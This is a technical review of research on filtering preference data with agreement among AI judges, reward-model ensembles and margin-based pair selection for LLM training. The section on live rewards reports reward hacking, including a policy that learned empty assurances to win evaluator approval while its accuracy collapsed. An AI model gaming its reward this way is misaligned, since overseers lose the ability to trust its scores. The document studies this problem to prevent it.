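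The comparison that comes closest to isolating the gap uses Donkey's prompts and pairs a GPT-4o answer with a weak one from Llama-3.2-1B. Training on these pairs gave a score of 16.8, against 21.4 for Donkey, a difference of 23 problems out of 500. That is a little less than twice the standard error, so the result is suggestive at best. Donkey's improvement over the original model is nine problems, which is easily within chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on MATH-500 changed noticeably with the seed, though less than on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. The falls after training on UltraFeedback are too large to attribute to chance.

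Training settings could also explain those falls. Meng and colleagues trained a Llama model with SimPO at several learning rates and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score dropped from 78.5 to 57.4 at the highest rate, but only to 77.0 at half that rate. Gemma-2-9B-it, a larger relative of the policy in the Donkey experiment, kept its score at every learning rate they tried. In both cases, the policy had generated the answers in its training pairs. The drop in score therefore depends on the learning rate and the model as well as the data, so comparing datasets under one training setup can't show how much of the drop the quality gap causes.

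Yin and Shi also argue that a large gap doesn't help if both answers are poor, and they point to the weak results with Llama-3.2-1B's answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues nearly the opposite, that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are weak. The table partly supports the hypothesis, because pairs of Llama-3.2-1B's answers raised a larger policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.70 to 43.29, though better answers raised it more.

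Donkey's small gaps also make its results on agreement less likely to apply to other datasets. Because the answers are so close in quality, the judges split on 37% of pairs, so a filter has many pairs to remove. Two competent judges would rarely disagree about whether GPT-4o or Llama-3.2-1B had written the better answer. On a dataset of such pairs, the second judge would cost just as much, but the filter would discard few pairs and could save little training.

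## Other training experiments with several judges

The Donkey experiment applied an agreement filter to pairs of answers from a stronger model. Other researchers have filtered a policy's own answers, cleaned the training data for reward models, or used panels of judges to reward a policy while it trains. Most of these projects changed several things at once, so the most useful comparisons are often in their ablations, which are runs that leave out one component at a time.

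### Filtering a policy's own answers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on just 1,871 of the 54,236 answers it had written. Their method, DMAPO, labels single answers instead of pairs:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 13,559 prompts.
2. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, score every answer from 1 to 10. One copy has a rubric for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness.
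3. A fourth copy, the process critic, looks for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims. If it finds any, it subtracts between 0.05 and 0.15 from all three scores.
4. The filter labels an answer desirable if all three scores are at least 7, and undesirable if all three are at most 4. The variance of the three scores must also be below 2.5. The filter discards everything else.

This left 951 desirable and 920 undesirable answers, and the policy trained on them for one epoch with KTO. The table compares the results with those from training the same policy on other sets, averaged over four seeds. GPT-4o graded the MT-Bench answers.

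| Training data | Answers | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| DMAPO without the variance rule | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6 |
| Random subset of the row above | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3 |
| UltraFeedback answers | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

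The DMAPO set clearly beats the other sets of the same size and one more than ten times as large. However, every other set in the table lowered the policy's MT-Bench score, and DMAPO raised it by only 0.09 points. The IFEval result is stronger evidence because programs check the answers. The gain there is 4.6 points, or about 25 of 541 prompts.

GPT-4o also compared DMAPO's answers with those of a policy trained with SimPO. On 200 prompts from a source that Yao and colleagues had not used for training, it chose DMAPO's answer 50.5% of the time and SimPO's 26.5%. But the SimPO policy had trained on 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, which other models had written, while the DMAPO policy had trained on its own answers, so the comparison can't show how much agreement between evaluators contributed to DMAPO's lead.

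The method did less for a stronger policy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.85 on MT-Bench before training and 7.80 after training on 1,852 filtered answers. The other training methods lowered its score further, to between 7.55 and 7.75, so the filter seems to have limited the decline. Mistral's score on MT-Bench's maths questions also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness rubric may penalise long derivations. MT-Bench has only a few maths questions, but DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback pairs lowered the maths score too, to 4.70 and 5.50.

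### What the extra evaluators added

Yao and colleagues also added the evaluators one at a time.

| Filter | Answers kept | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| One evaluator | 12,847 | 7.12 |
| Two evaluators | 5,203 | 7.22 |
| Three evaluators | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Three evaluators and the critic | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Going from one evaluator to three raised the score by 0.12 points, and adding the critic raised it by another 0.26. So agreement between evaluators accounts for less than a third of the improvement over a single evaluator. Without the critic, the policy would have been worse than the original model.

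The three-evaluator filter needed only a sixth as many answers as the single evaluator, but this is weak evidence of data efficiency because the amount of data barely mattered in this experiment. Training on 1,871 randomly chosen answers gave a score of 7.10, slightly higher than training on all 54,236.

The critic's large effect is also puzzling. The evaluators give whole-number scores in the examples that Yao and colleagues print. If they always do, the critic's penalty of at most 0.15 can only remove answers whose lowest score is exactly 7, by pushing that score below the threshold. This fits the drop from 2,043 answers to 1,871, but it would mean that removing those 172 answers helped more than removing the previous 52,000.

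The size of the penalty should not matter either, because 0.05 is enough to lower a 7 below the threshold. Yet when Yao and colleagues capped the total penalty at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the policies scored 7.37, 7.46 and 7.50. Either some scores were fractions, or policies trained on identical data can differ by 0.13 points. If identical data can produce that difference, the 0.12 points from the two extra evaluators could be noise.

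The variance rule raises a similar question. It removes answers whose scores have a variance of 2.5 or more. Three whole-number scores of at least 7 reach that variance only if they are 7, 7 and 10 or 7, 10 and 10. Among low scores, only 1, 1 and 4 or 1, 4 and 4 do. The rule should therefore remove very few answers, but dropping it increased the training set from 1,871 to 4,297. This would mean that more than half of the answers that met the score thresholds had one of these four patterns, which is hard to believe. The filter that produced the results may have differed from the published formula.

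Three rubrics in one model also probably do not count as three judges. The median variance was zero, so the evaluators all gave the same score as each other on at least half of the answers. When Yao and colleagues reduced the scores to pass or fail at 7, pairs of evaluators agreed 92.5% of the time on average. Much of that is because most answers fail, but agreement was still well above chance (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Since the rubrics are supposed to measure different qualities, this suggests that all three scores partly reflect one overall impression. If Qwen3-8B has learned a false claim as true, the factuality evaluator and the critic will probably both miss the error.

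The evaluators may give different scores without disagreeing. An accurate but rambling answer should score high for factuality and low for conciseness. DMAPO's filter is therefore closer to requiring that an answer be good in every respect than to identifying labels that judges agree on. This may be a sensible way to choose training data, but a single judge could apply the same filter with one longer rubric.

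Changing the model behind the evaluators made little difference. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen3-8B, 71.4% of the selected answers matched the original selection, and the policy scored 7.45 on MT-Bench. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 74.8% and 7.46. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, but each run used a single model for all the rubrics. A panel of different models would test agreement better.

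A more basic problem is that the single-evaluator control probably contains hardly any bad answers, because it consists of the 1,871 answers with the highest helpfulness scores. KTO learns from both good and bad answers, and DMAPO's set has about equal numbers of each. Yao and colleagues don't state how they labelled the control. If they marked every answer desirable, the policy had no bad answers to learn from, and this could explain the gap between 7.18 and 7.50 instead of the number of evaluators. A fairer control would use the 951 answers that one evaluator scored highest and the 920 it scored lowest.

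### What the DMAPO filter cost

DMAPO took 13.8 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Writing the answers took 6.4 hours, scoring them 6.8 and training 0.6. KTO on 20,000 UltraFeedback answers took 3.8 hours, and DPO on 10,000 pairs took 2.0. The KTO and DPO figures leave out the work of creating UltraFeedback, which other researchers had already done.

Three evaluators scored each answer and the critic read it, for a total of about 217,000 evaluations, or 116 for every answer that the filter kept. If all four evaluations used the same amount of compute, a single evaluator would have reduced the total to about 8.7 hours, so the other two evaluators and the critic increased total compute by nearly 60%.

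A developer can recover some of this time by using the same answers for several training runs. Each run takes 3.2 hours less than KTO on 20,000 answers, so five runs would make up for the 13.2 hours of writing and scoring. Yao and colleagues reused their answers by forming 742 pairs from prompts with both a desirable and an undesirable answer. DPO on those pairs scored 7.35, compared with 7.08 for DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. But the answers come from one policy, and the method requires a new set for each new policy.

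### Unanimous labels for a grammar-correction model

Ryu and colleagues had three AI judges compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences, then used the unanimous labels to train a small reward model called SURE. The judges labelled 8,093 pairs and agreed on the better correction in 4,846 of them (59.9%). Ryu and colleagues trained on a random 2,400 of those, so they collected about ten verdicts for each training pair. Using all the unanimous pairs would have reduced that to about five.

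SURE's choices matched human preferences about 80% of the time on a standard test of grammar-correction metrics. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the three judges, matched them 73% to 75% of the time when Ryu and colleagues prompted it to rank the same corrections. It is encouraging that SURE outperformed a judge it learned from, but SURE also learned from labels for individual errors and for qualities such as fluency. Ryu and colleagues did not train a version on one judge's labels or on majority votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether unanimity helped.

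The human check described earlier only partly supports the filter. People reached a consensus significantly more often on the kept pairs than on the discarded ones (p = 0.027), so the filter probably finds clearer comparisons. But the AI labels' higher accuracy on the kept pairs could easily be chance, because only 50 pairs had a human consensus.

Ryu and colleagues required unanimity only for the overall verdict, and used the judges' majority vote for grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. In the 2,400 training pairs, the winning correction was also the more grammatical one 99% of the time and the more fluent one 91% of the time, but the more faithful one only 53% of the time. The unanimous labels therefore contain a lot of information about grammar and almost none about faithfulness. An agreement filter selects for the qualities that all the judges weigh heavily, and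 a reward model trained only on the overall verdicts would get little training signal about the others.

### Checking existing labels against human-guided models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied a kind of agreement filter to a much larger collection of 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. These pairs already had labels, often from AI models, and the filter was meant to find the wrong labels.

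The first stage covered about a million pairs. Human annotators checked some under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. A group of language models labelled others, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts. This stage produced two reward models. The "gold" model was trained only on human-verified labels, while the "best" model was trained on the language models' labels and had the highest accuracy on the human labels.

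The second stage used these models to check tens of millions of existing labels, with two rules:

- If the best reward model gives the labelled winner more than a 50% chance of being better, the pair keeps its label. Otherwise, the language models judge it again.
- Under a stricter rule, the original label has to match the gold reward model and also either the language models' verdict or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling.

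So the agreement here is between an old label and models guided by people, rather than among independent judges with equal standing. The two reward models are closely related by design, because one was trained on human labels and the other on labels guided by them.

The filtering greatly improved the reward models. In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. But after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, an 8-billion-parameter model had overtaken the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This is very efficient per pair but much less efficient per label, because the curation relied on people verifying up to 500,000 pairs. At the 50 cents per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* assumes in a budgeting example, this would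 cost up to $250,000.

Most of the benefit came from human guidance. The table shows average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks after eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Labels that passed a check by language models and the best reward model | 74.2 |
| Labels that passed a check with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The row above, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

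Automatic checking improved the score by 2.0 points and human-guided checking by 6.8. In a separate test of a single round, filtering with a panel of language models alone added 0.1 points. Disputed pairs can still be useful. In the last row, reversing old labels when a reliable judge disagreed with them added another 4 points, a gain that would be lost if a filter discarded those pairs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* directly tests whether two reward models find wrong labels better than one. People checked samples of the labels each filter had kept and of those it had reversed.

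| Reward models in the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Switching to a better judge improved the results far more than adding a second one. Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone. Combining the two human-guided models improved on the gold model by 2 and 4 points, while replacing the larger older model with the gold model improved the results by 12 and 27 points.

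Most of these results are about reward models, but the new 8-billion-parameter reward model also produced a better policy. Reinforcement learning with it raised a Llama policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9. The older 27-billion-parameter model raised the average to 34.4, and the older 8-billion-parameter model lowered it to 31.6. Each policy had a single judge during training.

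### Panels as live rewards

In reinforcement learning, a judge scores new answers that the policy writes throughout training. The policy therefore has many chances to learn to write answers that the judge overrates, and the score can then keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. A panel of judges might prevent this without improving data efficiency, because the policy may still need as many answers and verdicts.

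*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores *r<sub>j</sub>* of *M* reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j r_j, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_j r_j, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_j(r_j)$$

Suppose three judges give answer A scores of 6, 6 and 6, and answer B scores of 5, 5 and 11. B has the higher mean (7 against 6), so one judge's high score is enough to make the policy favour it. The minimum favours A, by 6 to 5. The variance penalty with λ at 0.25 also favours A, because B's variance of 8 reduces its reward to 5 while A's stays at 6. Using the minimum protects the policy from an overrated answer as long as at least one judge does not overrate it.

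The minimum and the penalty work like an agreement filter applied during training, and like the filter, they miss errors that all the judges share. If all three judges give a bad answer a 9, it wins under every rule. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a panel's scores alone can't reveal such errors. For example, if every judge overrates tidy answers by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if tidy answers were two points better.

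Afrin and Shihab also tested these rules on school mathematics problems. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges chose one. This is a simpler form of optimisation than training, but it also favours answers that the judges overrate. On 120 test problems, the best single judge chose a correct answer 9 times, the mean of five judges 12 times, and the minimum and the variance penalty 13 times each. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer 44 times. Chance could explain all the differences from the mean.

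The panel had a clearer effect on the scores than on the choices. The best single judge overrated its chosen answers significantly more than the mean of the five did. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges chose a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they needed five times as many verdicts.

Afrin and Shihab's theory helps to explain why a developer might still pay for those verdicts. If *v* bounds the variance of the error in the combined score and the judges choose among *K* answers, the expected overrating of the chosen answer, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is at most

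$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

A panel reduces *v* to the extent that its members' errors cancel out. Having one judge score 160 answers takes as many verdicts as having five judges each score 32, but it increases *K* and raises the bound by 21%. The larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but it also creates more chances for the judge to rate a bad answer too highly.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that averaging did not prevent reward hacking in a full training run. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model according to the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the real answers. When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned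 to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators from different model families, one of which was the policy itself. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators rewarded. Using the minimum of the four rewards might have delayed the collapse if one evaluator still scored those phrases low. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the prompts worked much better than adding evaluators, and accuracy then declined only slightly.

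Using a panel as a live reward also takes more computation, because every judge has to score each new answer throughout training. A fixed dataset, by contrast, has to be judged only once. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that an ensemble of reward models takes extra memory and compute, and proposes estimating uncertainty within a single reward model instead.

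### Panels against the best single judge

A panel could still improve data efficiency if the policy learned more from its combined verdicts than from any one judge's. The simplest test is to compare a majority vote with the best judge on the panel. In Ryu and colleagues' data, the vote was slightly less accurate than the best judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, has a similar result with eight AI judges. People could prefer either answer or call a tie. In one condition, the majority vote matched their choice 47.87% of the time and the best single judge 48.14%. In the other, the vote matched it 50.43% of the time and the best judge 50.32%.

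The vote may still be useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge in the first condition and GPT-5.4 in the second, and the vote was nearly as accurate as each. But after DPO on human preferences, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, matched people's choices 50.54% of the time in the first condition and 55.76% in the second, significantly more often than the eight-judge vote in both.

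*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write grading rubrics, using judges' verdicts as the reward, and compares the policies that result from a single judge and from a panel. The single-judge policy scored 69.3%. With a panel of five small models, the policy scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, depending on how the verdicts were combined; the methods included averaging and majority voting. *EvoLM* attributes the drop to judges that use the scoring scale differently, so that averaging their scores distorts the ranking. However, Qwen3-1.7B was both the training judge and the judge in the final evaluation, which may have favoured the single-judge policy.

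The best result for a panel comes from Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with AI judges scoring its answers against a rubric. The choice of judge substantially affected the policy, and simply averaging several judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to judges that were confident in their scores, as measured by the probabilities the judges assigned to them, and excluded from each update the answers on which the judges disagreed most. The policy trained this way beat every single-judge policy on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

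Leaving out disputed answers is very close to an agreement filter, so this is some of the better evidence that agreement can improve a policy and not just keep it from getting worse. The confidence weighting may account for part of the gain, though, and could help a single judge too. The method also used extra compute, because several judges scored each answer and the policy generated disputed answers that were then dropped. Showing that the panel saves data or compute would require a comparison with the best single judge given the same total compute, which could go toward more answers or a longer run.

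## Experiments that select pairs with a single judge

The Donkey experiment did not show whether an agreement filter does more than pick pairs with a clear gap in quality. A single judge's margin could also identify such pairs, and other researchers have tested that approach by training policies on pairs selected by margin.

### Why agreement favours wide margins

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs. Half are close, with a reward gap of 0.5 between the answers, and half are wide, with a gap of 3. Two judges share the same rewards and err independently, at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They agree on 53% of the close pairs and 91% of the wide ones, so keeping only the pairs they agree on leaves about 7,200, of which 63% are wide.

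Suppose the first judge is a reward model whose margin equals the true gap plus a random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution, this judge picks the better answer exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The developer could then skip the second judge and keep the 7,200 pairs with the widest margins. The table shows calculated values.

| Selection rule | Verdicts | Pairs kept | Share that are wide | Correct labels |
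|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, random pairs | 7,200 | 7,200 | 50% | 78.8% |
| Two judges, agreed pairs | 20,000 | 7,200 | 63% | 89.9% |
| One judge, widest margins | 10,000 | 7,200 | 62% | 86.5% |
| One judge, widest margins among 20,000 pairs | 20,000 | 7,200 | 81% | 94.0% |

Selecting pairs by margin alone provides about 70% of the improvement in label accuracy with half the verdicts, and it yields almost the same mix of pairs. Using the other 10,000 verdicts on new pairs gives more accurate labels than selecting by agreement does, but it requires twice as many answers, and pairs with wide margins carry less information about the reward.

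The example assumes that the judge's errors are random. If a judge overrates long answers, some of its widest margins will be on pairs it gets wrong, and a margin filter will keep them. A second judge without that bias could catch these mistakes. This is the best reason to add a second judge, and it only applies if the two judges have different biases.

### Filters that keep the widest margins

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared selecting pairs by one margin with selecting them by two. The first margin came from a Skywork reward model. The second came from a small Llama model they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and it measures how much that training raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. For both, a positive margin means that the model agrees with the dataset's label.

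To combine the margins, they converted each one to a rough probability that the label is correct and multiplied the odds, so one low margin is enough to move a pair well down the ranking. For each rule, they then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on 2,000 pairs chosen by that rule. The table shows the win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Summaries | Dialogue | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
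| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest reward-model margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Highest DPO-model margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Highest combined scores | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Reward-model margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative reward-model margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Neither margin was reliable on its own. Pairs selected by the DPO model's margin did worse than random ones on summaries, and those selected by the reward model's margin did slightly worse than random ones on dialogue. Combining the margins came within about two points of the best result on every task and was far ahead on summaries. So adding a second margin mainly helped when the first selected pairs badly. The two margins were only weakly correlated, which probably helped. Margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter DPO models were strongly correlated,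 so combining those two would probably have helped much less.

In a larger test, Deng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies on 6,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Averaged over the four combinations, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.5% with random pairs, 24.8% with pairs selected by the reward model's margin, 25.4% with pairs selected by the DPO model's margin, and 26.9% with pairs selected by both. Training on all of the roughly 60,000 pairs gave 24.5%. Selecting by either margin alone gave 70% to 80% of the improvement over random selection that using both gave, about the same share as in the calculated example.

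This experiment still doesn't test a single judge in isolation, because every pair already had a label from another source. The pairs with the highest reward-model margins are those where the reward model strongly agrees with that label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of a wide margin. The method also reduces the number of training pairs but not the number of verdicts, since both models had to score all 60,000 pairs to find 6,000.

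Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, come closer to a single-judge test. ArmoRM, one of the two judges in the Donkey experiment, supplied both the labels and the margins. Their score also uses the policy's own margin, which they compute from the average log-probability per token, as in SimPO:

$$M_{\text{AP}} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)|$$

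The first term is the judge's margin and the second is the policy's. A pair scores highly if the judge's margin is large and the policy's is still small. Policies trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores, about 24,000 pairs, beat policies trained on random subsets of the same size. The Llama policy led by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.7 on Arena-Hard, and the Gemma policy led by 6.2 and 7.1.

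Averaged over the two benchmarks, these leads are 3.6 and 6.7 points. The Donkey consensus set led its single-judge subsets by 3.7 and 3.9 points. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the experiments used different policies and datasets, and Huang and colleagues kept a smaller share of the pairs. Still, one judge and the policy's own probabilities can produce a gain of this size.

### Pairs that are too difficult for the policy

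Other researchers select pairs by how hard they are to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and measured its DPO loss on the other half. They did this three times and kept the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss. A low loss means that models trained on other pairs strongly agree with the label, so this is also a kind of agreement filter, but it uses computation instead of new verdicts.

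Training on the easier half, in order of difficulty, raised a Mistral policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and a Llama policy's from 18.2% to 24.9%. But six extra models, each trained on half the data, use as much training compute as three ordinary runs, so the whole procedure takes about 3.5 times as much compute as plain DPO, not counting scoring.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed the policy's capacity. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter policy to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. When they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, training did not improve, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem. The result shows that most of those labels were not simply backwards. But if the pairs were close to ties, their labels would be close to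 random, and reversing them would make little difference.

The gain may also depend on the evaluator and on answer length. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on a Llama policy with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. Compared with DPO, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues note that their method favours longer answers.

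Pang and colleagues also tested difficulty directly by dividing UltraFeedback into three bands by margin (the gap between the two answers' ratings) and training on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO did best on the widest margins and worst on the narrowest. This comparison holds the number of pairs constant, which many tests of margins do not. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), for example, raising the minimum margin from one to five cut the training set from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, so the effect of the margin can't be separated from the effect of less data.

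Close pairs may do harm because, when two answers are similar, DPO can widen the gap between their log-probabilities while making both less likely. Pang and colleagues therefore trained the model to imitate the chosen answer in the 7,387 closest pairs and used DPO for the rest. The length-controlled win rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4 to 16.6. The approach worked only for the very closest pairs; when they applied imitation to roughly half the dataset, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 3.8%, far below that of plain DPO.

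### The case for close pairs

Researchers in active learning, where the learner chooses what to have labelled, often recommend close pairs. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a partly trained Llama policy write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then computed the policy's own margin for each pair before collecting any labels. Labelling the pairs with the narrowest margins produced better policies than labelling random pairs, and labelling those with the widest margins produced worse ones. Over several rounds, narrow-margin selection kept improving the policy, while random selection brought little or no gain.

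The likely reason is that the policy had more to learn from these labels. Its ranking matched the judge's only 54% to 55% of the time on the narrow-margin pairs, compared with 61% to 63% on the wide-margin ones. But the experiment favoured narrow-margin pairs, because one reward model, PairRM, both provided the labels and served as the main evaluator. The labels therefore had no errors by that evaluator's standard. Human labels on narrow-margin pairs would be much noisier.

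Query-by-committee, an older method, trains several models on the labels collected so far and requests a new label wherever their predictions differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested a similar method. An ensemble of small reward models predicted the quality of answers from 30 language models, and one rule, InfoMax, chose the two answers whose comparison was most uncertain. Two new rules instead chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and they produced better policies and reward models than InfoMax and the other standard rules. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

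*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection. The method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then pairs with a large margin under the policy, so it did not test close pairs. With equal numbers of labels, the method did no better than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs from collapsing. A small Gemma policy lost 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy on average with random pairs and almost none with selected pairs. The differences were much smaller for the other policies.

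### Which pairs to label and which labels to trust

Distinguishing the policy's margin from the judge's resolves much of the conflict. A narrow margin in the policy means that it has not learned to rank the pair, so a correct label would be useful, but a narrow margin in the judge means that the label may be wrong. Similarly, disagreement among the members of a committee means that the existing labels don't settle how to rank the pair, while disagreement among judges means that a label for the pair is unreliable.

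| | Judge sees a wide gap | Judge sees a narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees a narrow gap | Train on the label | Buy another label, or imitate the chosen answer |
| Policy sees a wide gap | Skip the pair if the policy agrees, and check the label if it does not | Skip the pair |

Huang and colleagues' score favours the top-left cell and gives low priority to pairs on which the judge and the policy confidently disagree. In one such pair, ArmoRM preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. A score that counted such disagreement as something for the policy to learn would have ranked this pair very highly.

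Deng and colleagues found that the pairs with the widest margins under their DPO model were usually good choices, which seems to conflict with this result. But their model was separate from the policy, and a high margin meant it agreed with the label, so it acted as a second judge. Yang and colleagues measured the margin in the policy itself, before the pairs were labeled.

An agreement filter uses information only from the judges, not from the policy being trained. It removes many unreliable labels but keeps pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, which waste training compute. No filter of this kind will suit every policy. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that a pair's value depends on the model and the training setup as well as the data.

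### Many cheap labels or fewer good ones

Spending a labeling budget on agreement between judges is one way to trade quantity for quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this trade-off on yes-or-no classification tasks. A good label was the true answer and cost 1 dollar in an invented currency. A cheap label came from a small language model and cost 10 cents. Mallen and Belrose trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on cheap labels and then on good ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

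| Budget (dollars) | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

They describe three budget regimes. With a small budget, the developer should buy only cheap labels, because even the whole budget buys too few of them to train the model fully. With a large budget, the developer can afford enough good labels and should buy only those. In between, a mixture works best, with about half the money going to cheap labels at $257 but only about 4% at $1,025. The boundaries between regimes depend on the model, since larger models needed fewer labels.

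In the Donkey experiment, each consensus label took 3.2 verdicts. By analogy with Mallen and Belrose's work, a developer with a small budget should buy single labels on new pairs and pay for consensus labels only when more single labels stop helping. Skywork's scores were still rising at 10,000 pairs, so the Donkey experiment had probably not reached that point. The analogy is loose because Mallen and Belrose's good labels were true by definition, while two judges can agree on a wrong answer.

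The results also give limited support to labelling uncertain cases carefully. With a budget of $257, using the good labels for the items the partly trained model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it made no difference at larger budgets. A developer could do something similar by labelling each preference pair once and getting a second verdict only where the policy or the first judge is unsure.

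### The missing control

None of these experiments compares a consensus set with an equally large set chosen by one judge's margin. Such a test could start from 20,000 prompts with two answers each. Two judges would label the first 10,000 pairs, and the first judge would also label the rest. If the judges agreed as often as they did on Donkey, the main training sets would be:

| Training set | Verdicts needed | Pairs in training |
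|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which both judges agree | 20,000 | 6,300 |
| First judge's widest margins among the same 10,000 pairs | 10,000 | 6,300 |
| Random pairs with the first judge's labels | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| All 20,000 pairs with the first judge's labels | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| First judge's widest margins among all 20,000 pairs | 20,000 | 6,300 |

If the consensus set beat the pairs with the widest margins among the same 10,000, the second judge would have added something that the first judge's margin could not. If it also beat both of the other sets that need 20,000 verdicts, agreement would be a better use of a fixed labelling budget than either of them. The total cost, including the extra answers, would still have to be calculated separately.

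Another set would separate the effect of agreement from the effect of margin more precisely. The developer would sort the first 10,000 pairs into narrow bands by the first judge's margin, then randomly draw as many pairs from each band as the consensus set has in that band. The new set would have the same distribution of margins as the consensus set, but the developer would select it without using the second judge. Many pairs would appear in both sets, so the resulting policies would differ only slightly, and detecting the difference would take more training runs.

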